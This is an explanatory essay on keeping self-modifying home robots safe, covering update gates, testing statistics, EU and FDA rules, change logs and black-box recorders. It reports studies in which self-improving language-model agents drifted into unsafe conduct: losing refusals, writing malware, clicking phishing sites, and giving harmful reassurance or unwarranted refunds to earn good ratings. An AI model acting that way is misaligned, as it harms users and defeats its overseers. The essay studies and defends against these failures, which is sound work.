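Plain-language rules are useful because a carer can read and amend them. "Never move a walking aid out of its owner's reach" would cover the case exactly, but it is less certain that the robot would follow it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), also from Google DeepMind, gave models a description of a robot's physical limits and a picture of some objects, and asked them to point to those the robot could safely handle. A typical instruction put the limit at 10 kg for one arm and 20 kg for two. Across 164 such tests, the models of September 2025 broke the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. The best of them recognised the type of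 risk in a written scenario with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent, so they were much better at recognising danger in general than at judging what a particular gripper can hold. Newer models very probably do better. Even so, learned software can fail to follow a payload limit in a prompt, so an operating limit has to be enforced outside that software, for example by a load sensor that cuts the lift at 10 kg.

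More recent models still cause semantic harm when they control a robot directly. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a real one. In one task, the user tells the robot to put "the item on the left" into water, and the item is a phone. In another, a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. Without added safeguards, six leading models caused or risked harm in many runs, from 9 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77 per cent for Grok 4.7 on the real arm. None of these models had learned anything in service, so semantic hazards are already a problem for robots whose models stay fixed. Self-directed change adds new hazards that no benchmark contains.

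Zhu and colleagues propose a safeguard that resembles a safety monitor but can judge meaning. One gate reviews the task before planning, a second reviews each action before it runs, and a third reviews each time the robot is about to open its gripper or pour. At each gate, a small, fast model takes the current camera images and a written safety policy as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold. In simulation, the gates reduced the harm rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 11.23 per cent to zero, slightly raised its rate of safe success, and added under 2 per cent to the running time. For GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, the harm rate fell from 61.23 to 12.68 per cent.

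On the real arm, four models caused no harm with the gates in place, but each had only 13 runs. A robot that did harm in one run out of five would still complete 13 runs without harm about once in 18 attempts. The gates also depend on a learned model, so nobody can verify them in the way that engineers verify a halting program. Their great advantage for a robot that changes itself is that they are separate from what it learns. Weeks of evenings without complaints would have shifted the home-help robot's representation of the walking frame, but not the gate's. A gate that recognises a walking frame beside an old woman's bed might well block its removal, but it might instead register only a tidy hall and a clear bedroom floor. The harm comes hours after the action, when the robot is elsewhere, so it is harder to detect than the danger of holding a phone above a bowl of water.

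According to Parada, Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Both behaviours would help here, but *ARC* (2026), a proposal for robot governance, objects that passing such a test certifies a model under test conditions at most. It does not certify the whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. This seems right. Whether a robot may move the walking frame, for example, depends on who lives in the house.

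An overseer can sometimes turn a semantic hazard back into a physical one. The carer could put radio tags on the walking frame, the pill box and the telephone, and the monitor could then stop the robot from gripping anything with a tag. The monitor can enforce this rule without recognising a walking frame, and the rule holds however the robot's perception drifts, but it protects only the objects that somebody remembered to tag.

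### What the standards and the EU regulation require

Robot-safety standards deal mainly with the physical limits. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes two methods that correspond to limits discussed above. *Speed and separation monitoring* requires the robot to keep at least the distance calculated above, with allowances for a reaching arm and for uncertainty in the positions of the robot and the person. The person is assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s unless the system measures their actual speed. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but limits its force by body part, for example to 140 newtons for sustained pressure on the chest and 65 on the face.

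These documents concern factories. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, applies to the home and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Its protective measures include limits on operating space, speed and force. None of these standards gives much guidance on an object that is dangerous to remove.

Robots that learn fit awkwardly into this tradition. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) noted that the standards it examined, mostly for cars and industrial electronics, assumed a closed environment, and that good practice had traditionally been to keep machine learning out of safety-relevant tasks. The Simplex design respects that practice, since the safety function can keep working when the learned part fails. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the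 adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), a short summary of a magazine article, says that the rules for humanoids that work without fences are far from ready.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to design control systems that do not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A fixed monitor is the most natural way to comply. The maker must also establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, so it cannot leave the robot to learn them.

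The protection the clause gives depends on how the maker defines the task. Movement space is easy to map and enforce. But if the task is "tidying the home", a robot that wheels a walking frame from the bedside to the hall stays within both its task and its space. If the task is "putting away the objects on this list" and the frame is not listed, the same movement is a breach, but the monitor must be able to recognise it using perception that the robot has not altered.

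## Deciding which changes may take effect

When operating limits cannot prevent an accident like the one with the walking frame, somebody has to examine what the robot has learned before the robot acts on it. An *approval gate* is a test that an update must pass before it takes effect. The test can consist of a person reviewing a list of changes, a program running simulations overnight, or both. How much testing is feasible depends mainly on who changes the robot and how often.

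### Freezing, fleet releases and learning on site

The simplest choice is to freeze the robot's learning at delivery. The maker's pre-delivery tests then remain valid as long as the robot's body and surroundings stay roughly the same, but both eventually change. A frozen robot with a worn wrist goes on gripping as if the wrist were new. If its owner comes home from hospital with an unfamiliar kind of walking frame, the robot cannot learn what the frame is for.

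The maker can instead collect experience from many homes, train a new version, test it and release it to the whole fleet, as Figure and 1X do. One round of testing then covers every house, and the maker can try the release in a hundred homes for a month before sending it to the rest. The drawbacks are that recordings leave the home, improvements arrive slowly, and the release suits the average household, so it will never include details such as one woman's habit of keeping her glasses on the left arm of her chair.

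A robot that changes itself can learn about the glasses by the end of the week, without sending any recordings away. Its maker agrees beforehand which parts of the robot may change, how far, and what tests each update must pass. But after a month every robot in the fleet is slightly different, and nobody has tested any of them as a whole.

*ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs that has not been peer reviewed, caps a robot's autonomy according to how it learns or is updated. Its scale runs from A0, remote control, to A5, unrestricted operation. A robot that is frozen or has gated updates may reach A4. One that learns on site may reach A3, and one that learns from the fleet may reach only A2 unless each site has its own gate. Fleet learning probably ranks lowest because a mistake from one house can spread to all the others. Gated updates rank as high as no updates at all, which is reasonable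 only if the gate is good.

A maker can choose a different arrangement for each part of the robot. It could freeze the software that detects people, improve how the robots walk through updates to the whole fleet, and let each robot learn for itself where things belong. The walking-frame accident came from learning where things belong, which such a maker would probably consider the least dangerous of the three.

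### Five layers of defence

Nguyen and colleagues organise the existing safety methods into five layers and send a proposed update through them. The general tests, which need less computation, come before the more demanding ones, so an update that changes too much never reaches the simulator.

The easiest test to apply is a cap on the size of the change, called a *trust region*. The cap should limit the harm a bad update can do before somebody notices and reverses it. It can vary with the robot's uncertainty. For example, after a technician replaces the gripper, a world model trained with the old one predicts grasping badly. The gate should then allow only small corrections to grasping until the robot has more experience with the new gripper, and larger ones after that.

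The *verification gate* runs the updated robot in a physics simulator or a learned world model before the update reaches the hardware, so its result is only as reliable as that simulator or model.

The next layer forbids any update that worsens a *protected skill*, meaning a safety-critical ability. A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on one can damage another. An update might improve the robot's average performance while erasing something it rarely does but must do well, such as stopping when someone shouts. Some forgetting is useful, since a robot should forget where the armchair stood before the furniture was moved. The layer therefore allows forgetting as long as no protected skill gets worse. Nguyen and colleagues call this requirement *monotonicity* and report that, to their knowledge, no existing humanoid system explicitly enforces it.

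A rule that no update may make a protected skill worse is hard to enforce literally. If a robot stops correctly in 95 per cent of cases and each nightly test has 100 trials, chance alone moves the score by about 2 percentage points, so an unchanged skill will often appear slightly worse. With twenty protected skills, almost every harmless update would fail at least one test. The maker must therefore allow some tolerance. But if each update is compared with the previous night's version, a tolerance of half a percentage point permits a loss of 15 points in a month, so the maker should compare updates with an approved version instead.

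An *alignment check* compares what the robot is now trying to achieve with what its operator and users want. This matters most for robots that write their own rewards or practice tasks, because possibly no one has read those rewards or tasks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a robot version of ShieldAgent could check proposed updates against safety standards. ShieldAgent is a program that turns written policies into rules and checks a software agent's actions against them. Its recall was 90.1 per cent, so it missed about one violation in ten.

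The outermost layer, the *human envelope*, is people's power to pause the learning, return the robot to an earlier state, and put some components, such as a validated walking controller, off limits to any update. Updates do not have to pass this layer, but it is the only one that still works after they take effect.

### Measuring what an update has damaged

Two of the measures that Nguyen and colleagues propose would show whether the gates are working. The *forgetting rate* is

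φ(τ) = (1/|K|) × Σ over k in K of ( best a_k so far − a_k(τ) )

where K is the set of skills the robot has mastered and a_k(τ) is its competence at skill k after round τ. If a robot has twenty skills, nineteen of them are at their best, and stopping on a shout has fallen from 0.99 to 0.59, the forgetting rate is 0.40/20, or 0.02. A loss of 2 per cent looks acceptable, although the robot now ignores two shouts in five. The average is useful for comparing learning methods, but an overseer needs the score for each protected skill.

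The *safety-regression rate* σ(T) is the share of rounds up to T in which the robot was outside its admissible region, the set of states that meet the safety requirements. A robot that updated itself every night for a year and was outside the region after four updates has a rate of 4/365, or about 1.1 per cent. The gates are supposed to keep this rate at zero. If the same simulator is used to approve updates and count violations, the count will also miss any unsafe update that gets past the gate, so it needs a separate source of evidence, such as physical spot checks or reports from carers.

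### What went wrong in software agents that changed themselves

The best evidence that such gates are necessary comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied self-improving agents built on large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. These agents change through use, and the paper uses "misevolution" for changes that turn out harmful without an attacker or deliberately harmful training. The researchers tested four changeable parts of an agent.

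| What changed | How the agent changed it | Safety test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained itself on coding tasks of its own making for 200 steps | Harmful requests, every 10 steps | Share of safe answers fell gradually |
| Memory | Wrote down strategies from three rounds of software repairs | 160 requests for malicious code | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Built a tool for one task, then reused it where security mattered | 25 pairs of tasks, eight models | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average |
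| Workflow | Rearranged its own steps over 20 rounds to score better at coding | The same 160 requests | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

In the model experiments, safety declined even though the training data the models made for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training itself it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Extra safety training helped only a little. For one coding model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the level before self-training.

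The memory experiments are the closest to the walking frame. The researchers gave seven models 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with memories of past actions and the ratings they had earned. None of the models did anything unsafe without the memories, but in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, models that had them chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent had learned that reassurance gets good ratings, and advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the unsafe share to 51.4 per cent.

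In a longer run of 100 simulated conversations, a customer-service agent behaved well until somewhere between the fiftieth and sixtieth, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety score collapsed. A cap on the size of each change might not have helped, because the change was a single entry in its memory.

The agents were also poor at judging tools from outside. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of them. When explicitly told to check for danger, that model refused 69 per cent. In the workflow experiment, the agent followed a new arrangement that looked harmless, making three attempts at each task and combining them. The combining step gave the most weight to the most detailed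 attempt, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for malware.

These results are limited because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the memory figure in the table comes from one model, and the tool test did not include agents that do not build tools for comparison. Writing malware is also very different from tidying a bedroom. The mechanism carries over to robots, since in each case the agent improved at what it was measuring while a safety property that nobody was measuring got worse. Nguyen and colleagues match the four parts to their own scheme, pairing the model with a robot's policy and perception, memory with memory, and tools and workflow with the planning workflow and stored skills.

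### Body drift

The study examined a software agent, so it could not cover a robot's body. Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth way for a self-changing system to go wrong, *body drift*, which is a growing mismatch between the robot's body and its model of that body. The worn brakes that made the safety monitor act too late are an example.

Body drift also undermines approval gates, because the simulator uses the body model. If that model is still based on new brakes, an update that makes the robot drive a little faster near people will pass every simulated test and then fail in the kitchen. The monitor's morning braking test could also be used for the gate, if the simulator had to reproduce the measured results before it was used to test any update.

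### Three thousand trials

How many physical trials would show that an update is safe? Suppose the updated robot fails with probability p each time it tidies, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 tidyings, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At ten minutes each, the trials take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous work. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

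One failure in 1,000 is not an especially strict standard. A robot that barely met it and tidied every evening would fail about once every three years, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would average ten failures a night.

The maker of a fleet release can meet the standard easily. Fifty test robots finish 3,000 trials in ten hours, and the result applies to every house that receives the release. A robot that changes every night cannot meet the standard through physical testing. Even if it did nothing but trials for the 24 hours between updates, it would complete only 144, enough to show that it fails less than about 2 per cent of the time, and the next update would restart the count.

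The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues report that a Unitree G1 humanoid crossed a beam 0.2 m wide twenty times without failure. That is impressive, but the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. ARC would grant a robot conditional autonomy in an institution after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. If each task takes ten minutes, that is 2,400 trials with at most one intervention, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 500. But if the robot learns on site during those hours, it changes between trials, and that limit may not hold for the robot as it is at the end.

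Even 3,000 trials do not help if they leave out the important situation. The home-help robot would get a perfect score in a laboratory bedroom that had slippers and newspapers but no walking frame.

### Replacing physical trials with simulation and earlier evidence

The usual reply is that most of the trials can be simulated. Nguyen and colleagues describe GaussGym, a simulator that can build a photorealistic copy of a place from phone scans and runs more than 100,000 physics steps per second. At 50 steps for each simulated second, 3,000 ten-minute trials would take about 15 minutes. Simulating hands, blankets and a person is much slower than simulating walking, but the robot has all night to run the trials.

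Earlier evidence can also reduce the testing an update needs. Suppose the approved version has passed its 3,000 trials, and a replay of recorded evenings shows that the updated robot would act differently in only 2 per cent of them. The earlier trials still count for the other 98 per cent. For the 2 per cent, the tester has to show only that the update fails less than 5 per cent of the time, since 5 per cent of 2 per cent is 1 in 1,000. That takes 60 trials, or ten hours. The two bounds add up to a failure rate of 2 in 1,000, with somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence that both hold. This weaker guarantee is worth accepting because the testing takes a fiftieth of the time.

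Both savings depend on the simulator's accuracy. The real failure rate may be higher than the simulated one by as much as the share of evenings on which the simulator misses a real failure. If it misses one on 1 evening in 200, no number of simulated trials can show that the real failure rate is below 1 in 200. To establish that it misses a failure on fewer than 1 evening in 1,000, somebody would have to compare it with about 3,000 physical trials, which is the original testing burden again. The maker can do this once and use the result for many updates, but somebody must repeat at least part of the comparison as the robot's body and the household change.

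Simulation makes nightly updates feasible when the simulator is known to predict their effects well, as with a new route around the furniture. It offers much less assurance about how a frail person will react to the robot's actions.

### The law on changes after approval

Regulators face the same problem, since they usually approve a product once and expect it to stay the same. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk systems, a check that the system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the wording from before the July 2026 amendments, contains an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the initial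 assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

It is unclear how specific the provider has to be. Nobody at the factory decided that the home-help robot would learn to treat a walking frame as clutter. If the documentation only has to permit the robot to "learn where household objects belong", the update is arguably covered. If it must set out the tests that each lesson has to pass, the update is covered only if it passes them. The second reading seems more sensible, because the first would let a provider determine almost anything in advance with one vague sentence. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes similar uncertainty about how the exception fits with the EU's rules on medical devices.

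In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and Article 43 is not one of them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that machinery manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

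The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect listed parts of the AI Act, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and incident reporting. Article 43 is missing from this list too, so a robot maker may have to document its planned changes without getting the corresponding exemption from reassessment.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It has its own definition of substantial modification, which covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard, or increase a risk enough that the machine needs further protective measures. The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The maker of a home robot might try to use that exclusion, although the existing safety standard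 for personal care robots follows the tradition of machinery safety standards.

For most machines, the manufacturer may carry out the conformity assessment itself. But if a safety component, or a system built into a machine, uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The body may examine a sample of the type, approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality system, or verify each machine individually. Examining a sample works poorly for a safety function that changes itself, because the machine in the house may no longer match the sample within a week.

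This may allow the maker of the design recommended in the previous section to assess its own robot. If a fixed monitor performs all the safety functions and only the tidying policy learns, no safety function is self-evolving. The design is safer, but no outside assessor would have to examine the policy that learned to remove the walking frame. For the amended AI Act's high-risk category, it is similarly unclear whether the tidying policy is a safety component. The Act's definition excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, but includes AI whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. The tidying policy serves convenience, and it arguably did not malfunction on the night of the fall.

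Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In guidance from December 2024, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new submission, provided that it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A robot that only tidies is not a medical device, but a similar plan would suit it. The plan might allow the robot to learn where to store new objects if, after every update, it still identifies all 200 items in a fixed set of photographs of walking aids, pill boxes, hearing aids and telephones as things to leave alone. An assessor could judge that plan without predicting what the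 robot will learn.

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation, and treats assurance of learning AI separately, as a harder problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency restricted its 2024 guidance on machine learning to systems trained before approval and then frozen. Aircraft makers can test a frozen network thoroughly and install it in every aircraft of a type, so they give up little by not letting it learn in flight. Freezing a home robot is a greater limitation because houses differ far more than cockpits do.

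### Would any gate have stopped the walking-frame update?

The cap on the size of each update would probably have let this one through. Suppose that, on the maker's scale, the robot's representation of the frame began at a distance of 1 from its representation of the laundry baskets and moved 0.02 closer each night. Each move is well below a cap of 0.05 per update, but after 40 nights they add up to 0.8. A further cap of 0.3 on the total movement since a person last approved the robot would have stopped the drift on the sixteenth night, though a technician would have learned from the alarm only that some representation had moved a long way.

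In the simulator, the updated robot would have cleared the bedroom floor, touched nobody and finished early. The simulation would have exposed the danger only if it had continued for several hours after the robot finished and included a resident who gets up in the dark and cannot walk unaided. Few engineers would think of simulating the time after the task is over. A gate that routinely simulated those hours might catch delayed harms such as a blocked doorway or a telephone put out of reach.

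A regression test would have caught the update most directly, provided that "leaves walking aids within reach" was on the list of protected skills. The robot would have left a walking frame beside the bed on the day of delivery but taken it away after the update. The test takes only a minute in simulation. A maker who had thought of walking frames could also have written an ordinary rule about them, but a test can cover many objects at once, including objects that look unlike anything in the rule.

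The check against the operator's intent needs less foresight, because somebody who knows the household can recognise the mistake when she sees it. Neither the woman nor her carer can judge an update to a neural network directly, because it is a list of changed numbers. But the robot's software could replay recent evenings with the old and new versions, find the objects they treat differently, and send the carer a photograph with a question: "From tonight, the robot will put this away. Is that all right?" If the carer received fifty such questions a week, she would soon approve them without looking. If she had received only one or two a week, limited to objects the robot had never put away before, she would very likely have seen the frame and answered no.

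## Recording what the robot did and what it changed

If an update passes every gate and the robot later causes harm, investigators have to work out what happened from the robot's records. An *event log*, which records what the robot sensed and did, is often enough for a frozen robot, because the maker can run the same software in the same situation and reproduce the mistake. A robot that changes itself may no longer have the software that made the mistake, so it also needs a *change log*, which records what it changed in itself. In the walking-frame case, the event log would show that the robot wheeled the frame into the hall at ten to ten. The change log would show when the robot began to classify frames as clutter and which evenings it learned this from.

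### The fields of the two logs

An entry in the event log might look like this:

| Field | Entry on the night of the fall |
|---|---|
| Time | 21:50:14 |
| Software version | 40 |
| Instruction and its source | Evening tidying, from the schedule |
| Sensor data | Camera image, joint positions, forces |
| What the software recognised | Clutter, beside the bed |
| Action chosen, with any stated reason | Put away in the hall, "clearing bedroom floor" |
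| Motor commands and actual movement | Grip, roll 6 m, release |
| Interventions | None by the safety monitor, none by a person |

The matching entry in the change log dates from early that morning:

| Field | Entry for the latest update |
|---|---|
| Time | 03:10 |
| Versions before and after | 39 and 40 |
| Component changed | Perception |
| Experience used | Event-log entries from the previous evening |
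| Settings of the learning procedure | Weight given to one evening, random seed |
| Gates passed, with scores | Size of change 0.02 (cap 0.05), all simulated tidyings completed |
| Approved by | Automatic, under rule 7 of the maker's update plan |
| Way back | Stored copy of version 39 |

If a program approved the update, the entry should identify the rule it applied and the person who wrote that rule, because an investigator could learn very little from the word "automatic" alone.

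The two logs are much more useful together. Each event is recorded with the version number that produced it, and each change is recorded with the events the robot learned from. Suppose the robot's representation of the frame drifted by 0.02 a night for forty nights, as in the earlier example. The change log contains forty nearly identical entries, and none is obviously the one that mattered. But an investigator can load a stored version, show it a photograph of the frame beside the bed and see whether it would take the frame away. If version 20 leaves the frame alone, she tries version 30, and so on, halving the range each time. Six tests are enough to find the night the robot's behaviour changed, provided it changed only once. Programmers use the same search to find the edit that broke a program.

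She can also look for the experience that led to the drift by repeating the learning without the evenings when the robot moved the frame and nobody objected. If the drift disappears, those evenings very probably caused it. She needs the original recordings and settings to do this, and even then the result may differ slightly, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

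None of this is standard practice. Nguyen and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to audit a robot's self-directed changes afterwards. They want makers to record what each change altered and how it affected the robot, and to log scores on protected skills continuously. The governance proposal *ARC* lists audit logs and proof of software versions for learning robots among the things that still need specifying.

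### Chained hashes

After an accident, the maker usually holds the logs and may have a strong interest in what they contain. A *cryptographic hash* makes later editing visible. It is a function that turns a file of any size into a short number, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. To chain the entries in a log, the robot includes the previous hash in the calculation of each new one:

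H(n) = hash( entry n, H(n−1) )

Suppose an employee alters entry 31 so that a failed test appears as a pass. The hash of entry 31 no longer matches the one on file. If he replaces that hash too, entry 32 no longer matches it, and each further correction creates a mismatch in the next entry, through to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the entire log can still rewrite it, however, because a computer can recalculate the whole chain in less than a second. To prevent this, the robot could send its latest hash every night to somebody outside the company, such as the care agency or an insurer. Those 32 bytes disclose nothing about the household, but they commit the maker to everything recorded up to that night. *ARC* suggests anchoring assessment records in a public blockchain for the same purpose. It also notes that a hash is evidence that a record existed at a certain time and that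 nobody has altered it since, but not that the test behind the record was any good. If the robot logs a walking frame as a laundry basket, the chain preserves the error. The chain also doesn't reveal events that the robot never logged, although numbered entries at regular intervals would at least expose a gap.

### Storage, and changes that people can read

Stored copies of earlier versions take up most of the space in a change log. A full copy of a model with 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 GB, so saving one every night requires about 2.2 TB a year. An ordinary hard disk can hold a year of copies for one robot. To store the copies for a fleet of 10,000 robots, the maker would need about 22,000 TB a year, and each household's upload would take 40 minutes a night at 20 megabits per second.

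If the robot instead keeps the large model frozen and learns only in an add-on module of 20 million parameters, each copy is 40 MB and takes 16 seconds to upload. A year of nightly copies comes to about 15 GB. Some research systems already confine learning this way. Nguyen and colleagues describe ResFiT, which freezes a trained policy and learns a small correction to each of its steps, and SkillsCrafter, which stores each new skill in a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model.

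For a single robot, narrowing the search for a cause matters more than saving storage. An investigator can compare one hash to confirm that the large model is still identical to the one the maker delivered. She can then switch off the add-on module. If the robot now leaves the frame where it is, the cause lies in the module. If the robot had instead adjusted all 3 billion parameters a little every night, she could not run this test and could only choose between complete versions of the model.

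A module of 20 million numbers is still unreadable, but some changes can take a form that people can read. The best example is Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. The language model receives the source code of a simulated environment and writes several of these functions as program code. Eureka trains a robot with each one, measures the results and has the language model revise the code. Nguyen and colleagues report that the resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by experts on 83 per cent of tasks, across 29 environments and 10 types of robot body. They point out that an engineer can read such code, compare two versions line by line and keep every version on file. People can also steer the process by commenting on the results.

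Suppose the home-help robot wrote its own rewards and one night replaced

reward = floor_clear − 2 × objection

with

reward = floor_clear + 0.5 × bedroom_clear − 2 × objection

A reviewer would immediately see that the robot now scores extra for clearing the bedroom, and could ask whether anyone wanted that. An entry in an external memory is just as easy to check. If the software agent that learned to hand out refunds had stored its lessons in its weights instead, its overseers would have had much more trouble finding out why it was handing them out.

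But a readable reward shows only what the robot is trying to achieve. In the walking-frame case, the measure of success was the same on the fortieth night as on the first, so a log of the reward code would have shown no changes. Meanwhile, the representation of the frame drifted in a part of the robot that nobody could read. Readable rewards and memories are worth having, but a maker that keeps records of only those would miss this kind of change.

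### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the *ethical black box*. They called it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. Winfield argues in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one in every robot.

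*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, followed with a draft standard. The box collects sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. By default, the box records movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image perhaps every ten, and spoken or typed commands whenever they occur. A typical decision entry contains a code for "turn left" and the reason, "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

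This is a sensible design for an event log, but the draft makes nearly all the useful fields optional. A record that contained only times, its own length and a checksum would comply. The checksum is also non-cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

The draft suits a self-changing robot less well. It has no dedicated field for learned changes. The robot's version number is optional and belongs in a general description of the robot, and the box holds only one such description. If the robot changes every night, an investigator cannot tell which version produced an event three weeks earlier. Manufacturers could easily fix this by defining a field of their own, which the standard allows, to attach the version number to every event.

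A bigger problem is that recorders overwrite old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The robot was standing in its charger 30 seconds before the woman fell. A 25-hour recorder would show the robot removing the frame, but none of the earlier evenings from which it had learned to do so.

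Engineers have also built recorders for research robots. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the Robotic Black Box of Mitrevski and colleagues, a separate component that stores the messages between a robot's programs in a database, which investigators can search by time and source. Someone has to choose in advance which kinds of message it records, so if a robot later builds itself a new skill that sends a different kind, those messages may go unrecorded.

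### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's RoboTIPS project set out to test the black box in mock accidents, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. One of its scenarios closely resembles the walking-frame case. In bidt's *Responsible Robotics*, an elderly woman who lives with a care robot is found unconscious on the floor while the robot bumps aimlessly back and forth. In April 2022, RoboTIPS rehearsed an investigation with Pepper, a humanoid social robot, partly to learn how much of people's contact with robots a recorder needs to capture.

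A later trial shows that an event log is useful but can easily fail. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an enactment from February 2024 in which a volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms. Paul scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Later, while Paul is working alone, a box drops on his face. Every second, the exoskeleton's black box recorded six values from muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the enactment or the script, then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

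The investigators explained Paul's accident with high confidence. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when he fell, which indicated that the exoskeleton had lost power, and the organisers had indeed disconnected it. The investigators could not be sure whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle. He denied it, and the log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. The log also recorded only one reading a second, so it might have missed a quick shove. The investigators' recommendations included an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

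Investigators who did not know the script found the planted cause, a loss of power. This is reassuring, but a loss of power is about the easiest cause to find in a log. The trial supports using event logs in robots, but it did not test change logs, because nothing in the scenario depended on what the exoskeleton had learned.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Road vehicles offer a better precedent for linking events to software. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes two devices that a United Nations working group has proposed for automated vehicles. An *event data recorder* stores how the vehicle behaved around the time of a crash, and a separate data storage system covers the automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep themselves in lane, requires the data storage system to record when automated driving switches on or off, when the driver is asked to take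 over and when an emergency manoeuvre begins. It must also be clear which software version was present for each event.

Recording the version number is enough for a car whose software changes only when the maker issues a release, because the maker has a copy of every version. For a home robot that changes itself, a version number is useful only if somebody has kept a copy of that robot's software as it was at the time of the incident.

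### Logging duties in European law

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, in the copy published by Better Regulation, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring after the sale. A log can reveal a substantial modification only if it records changes, so the article comes close to requiring a change log. It prescribes minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

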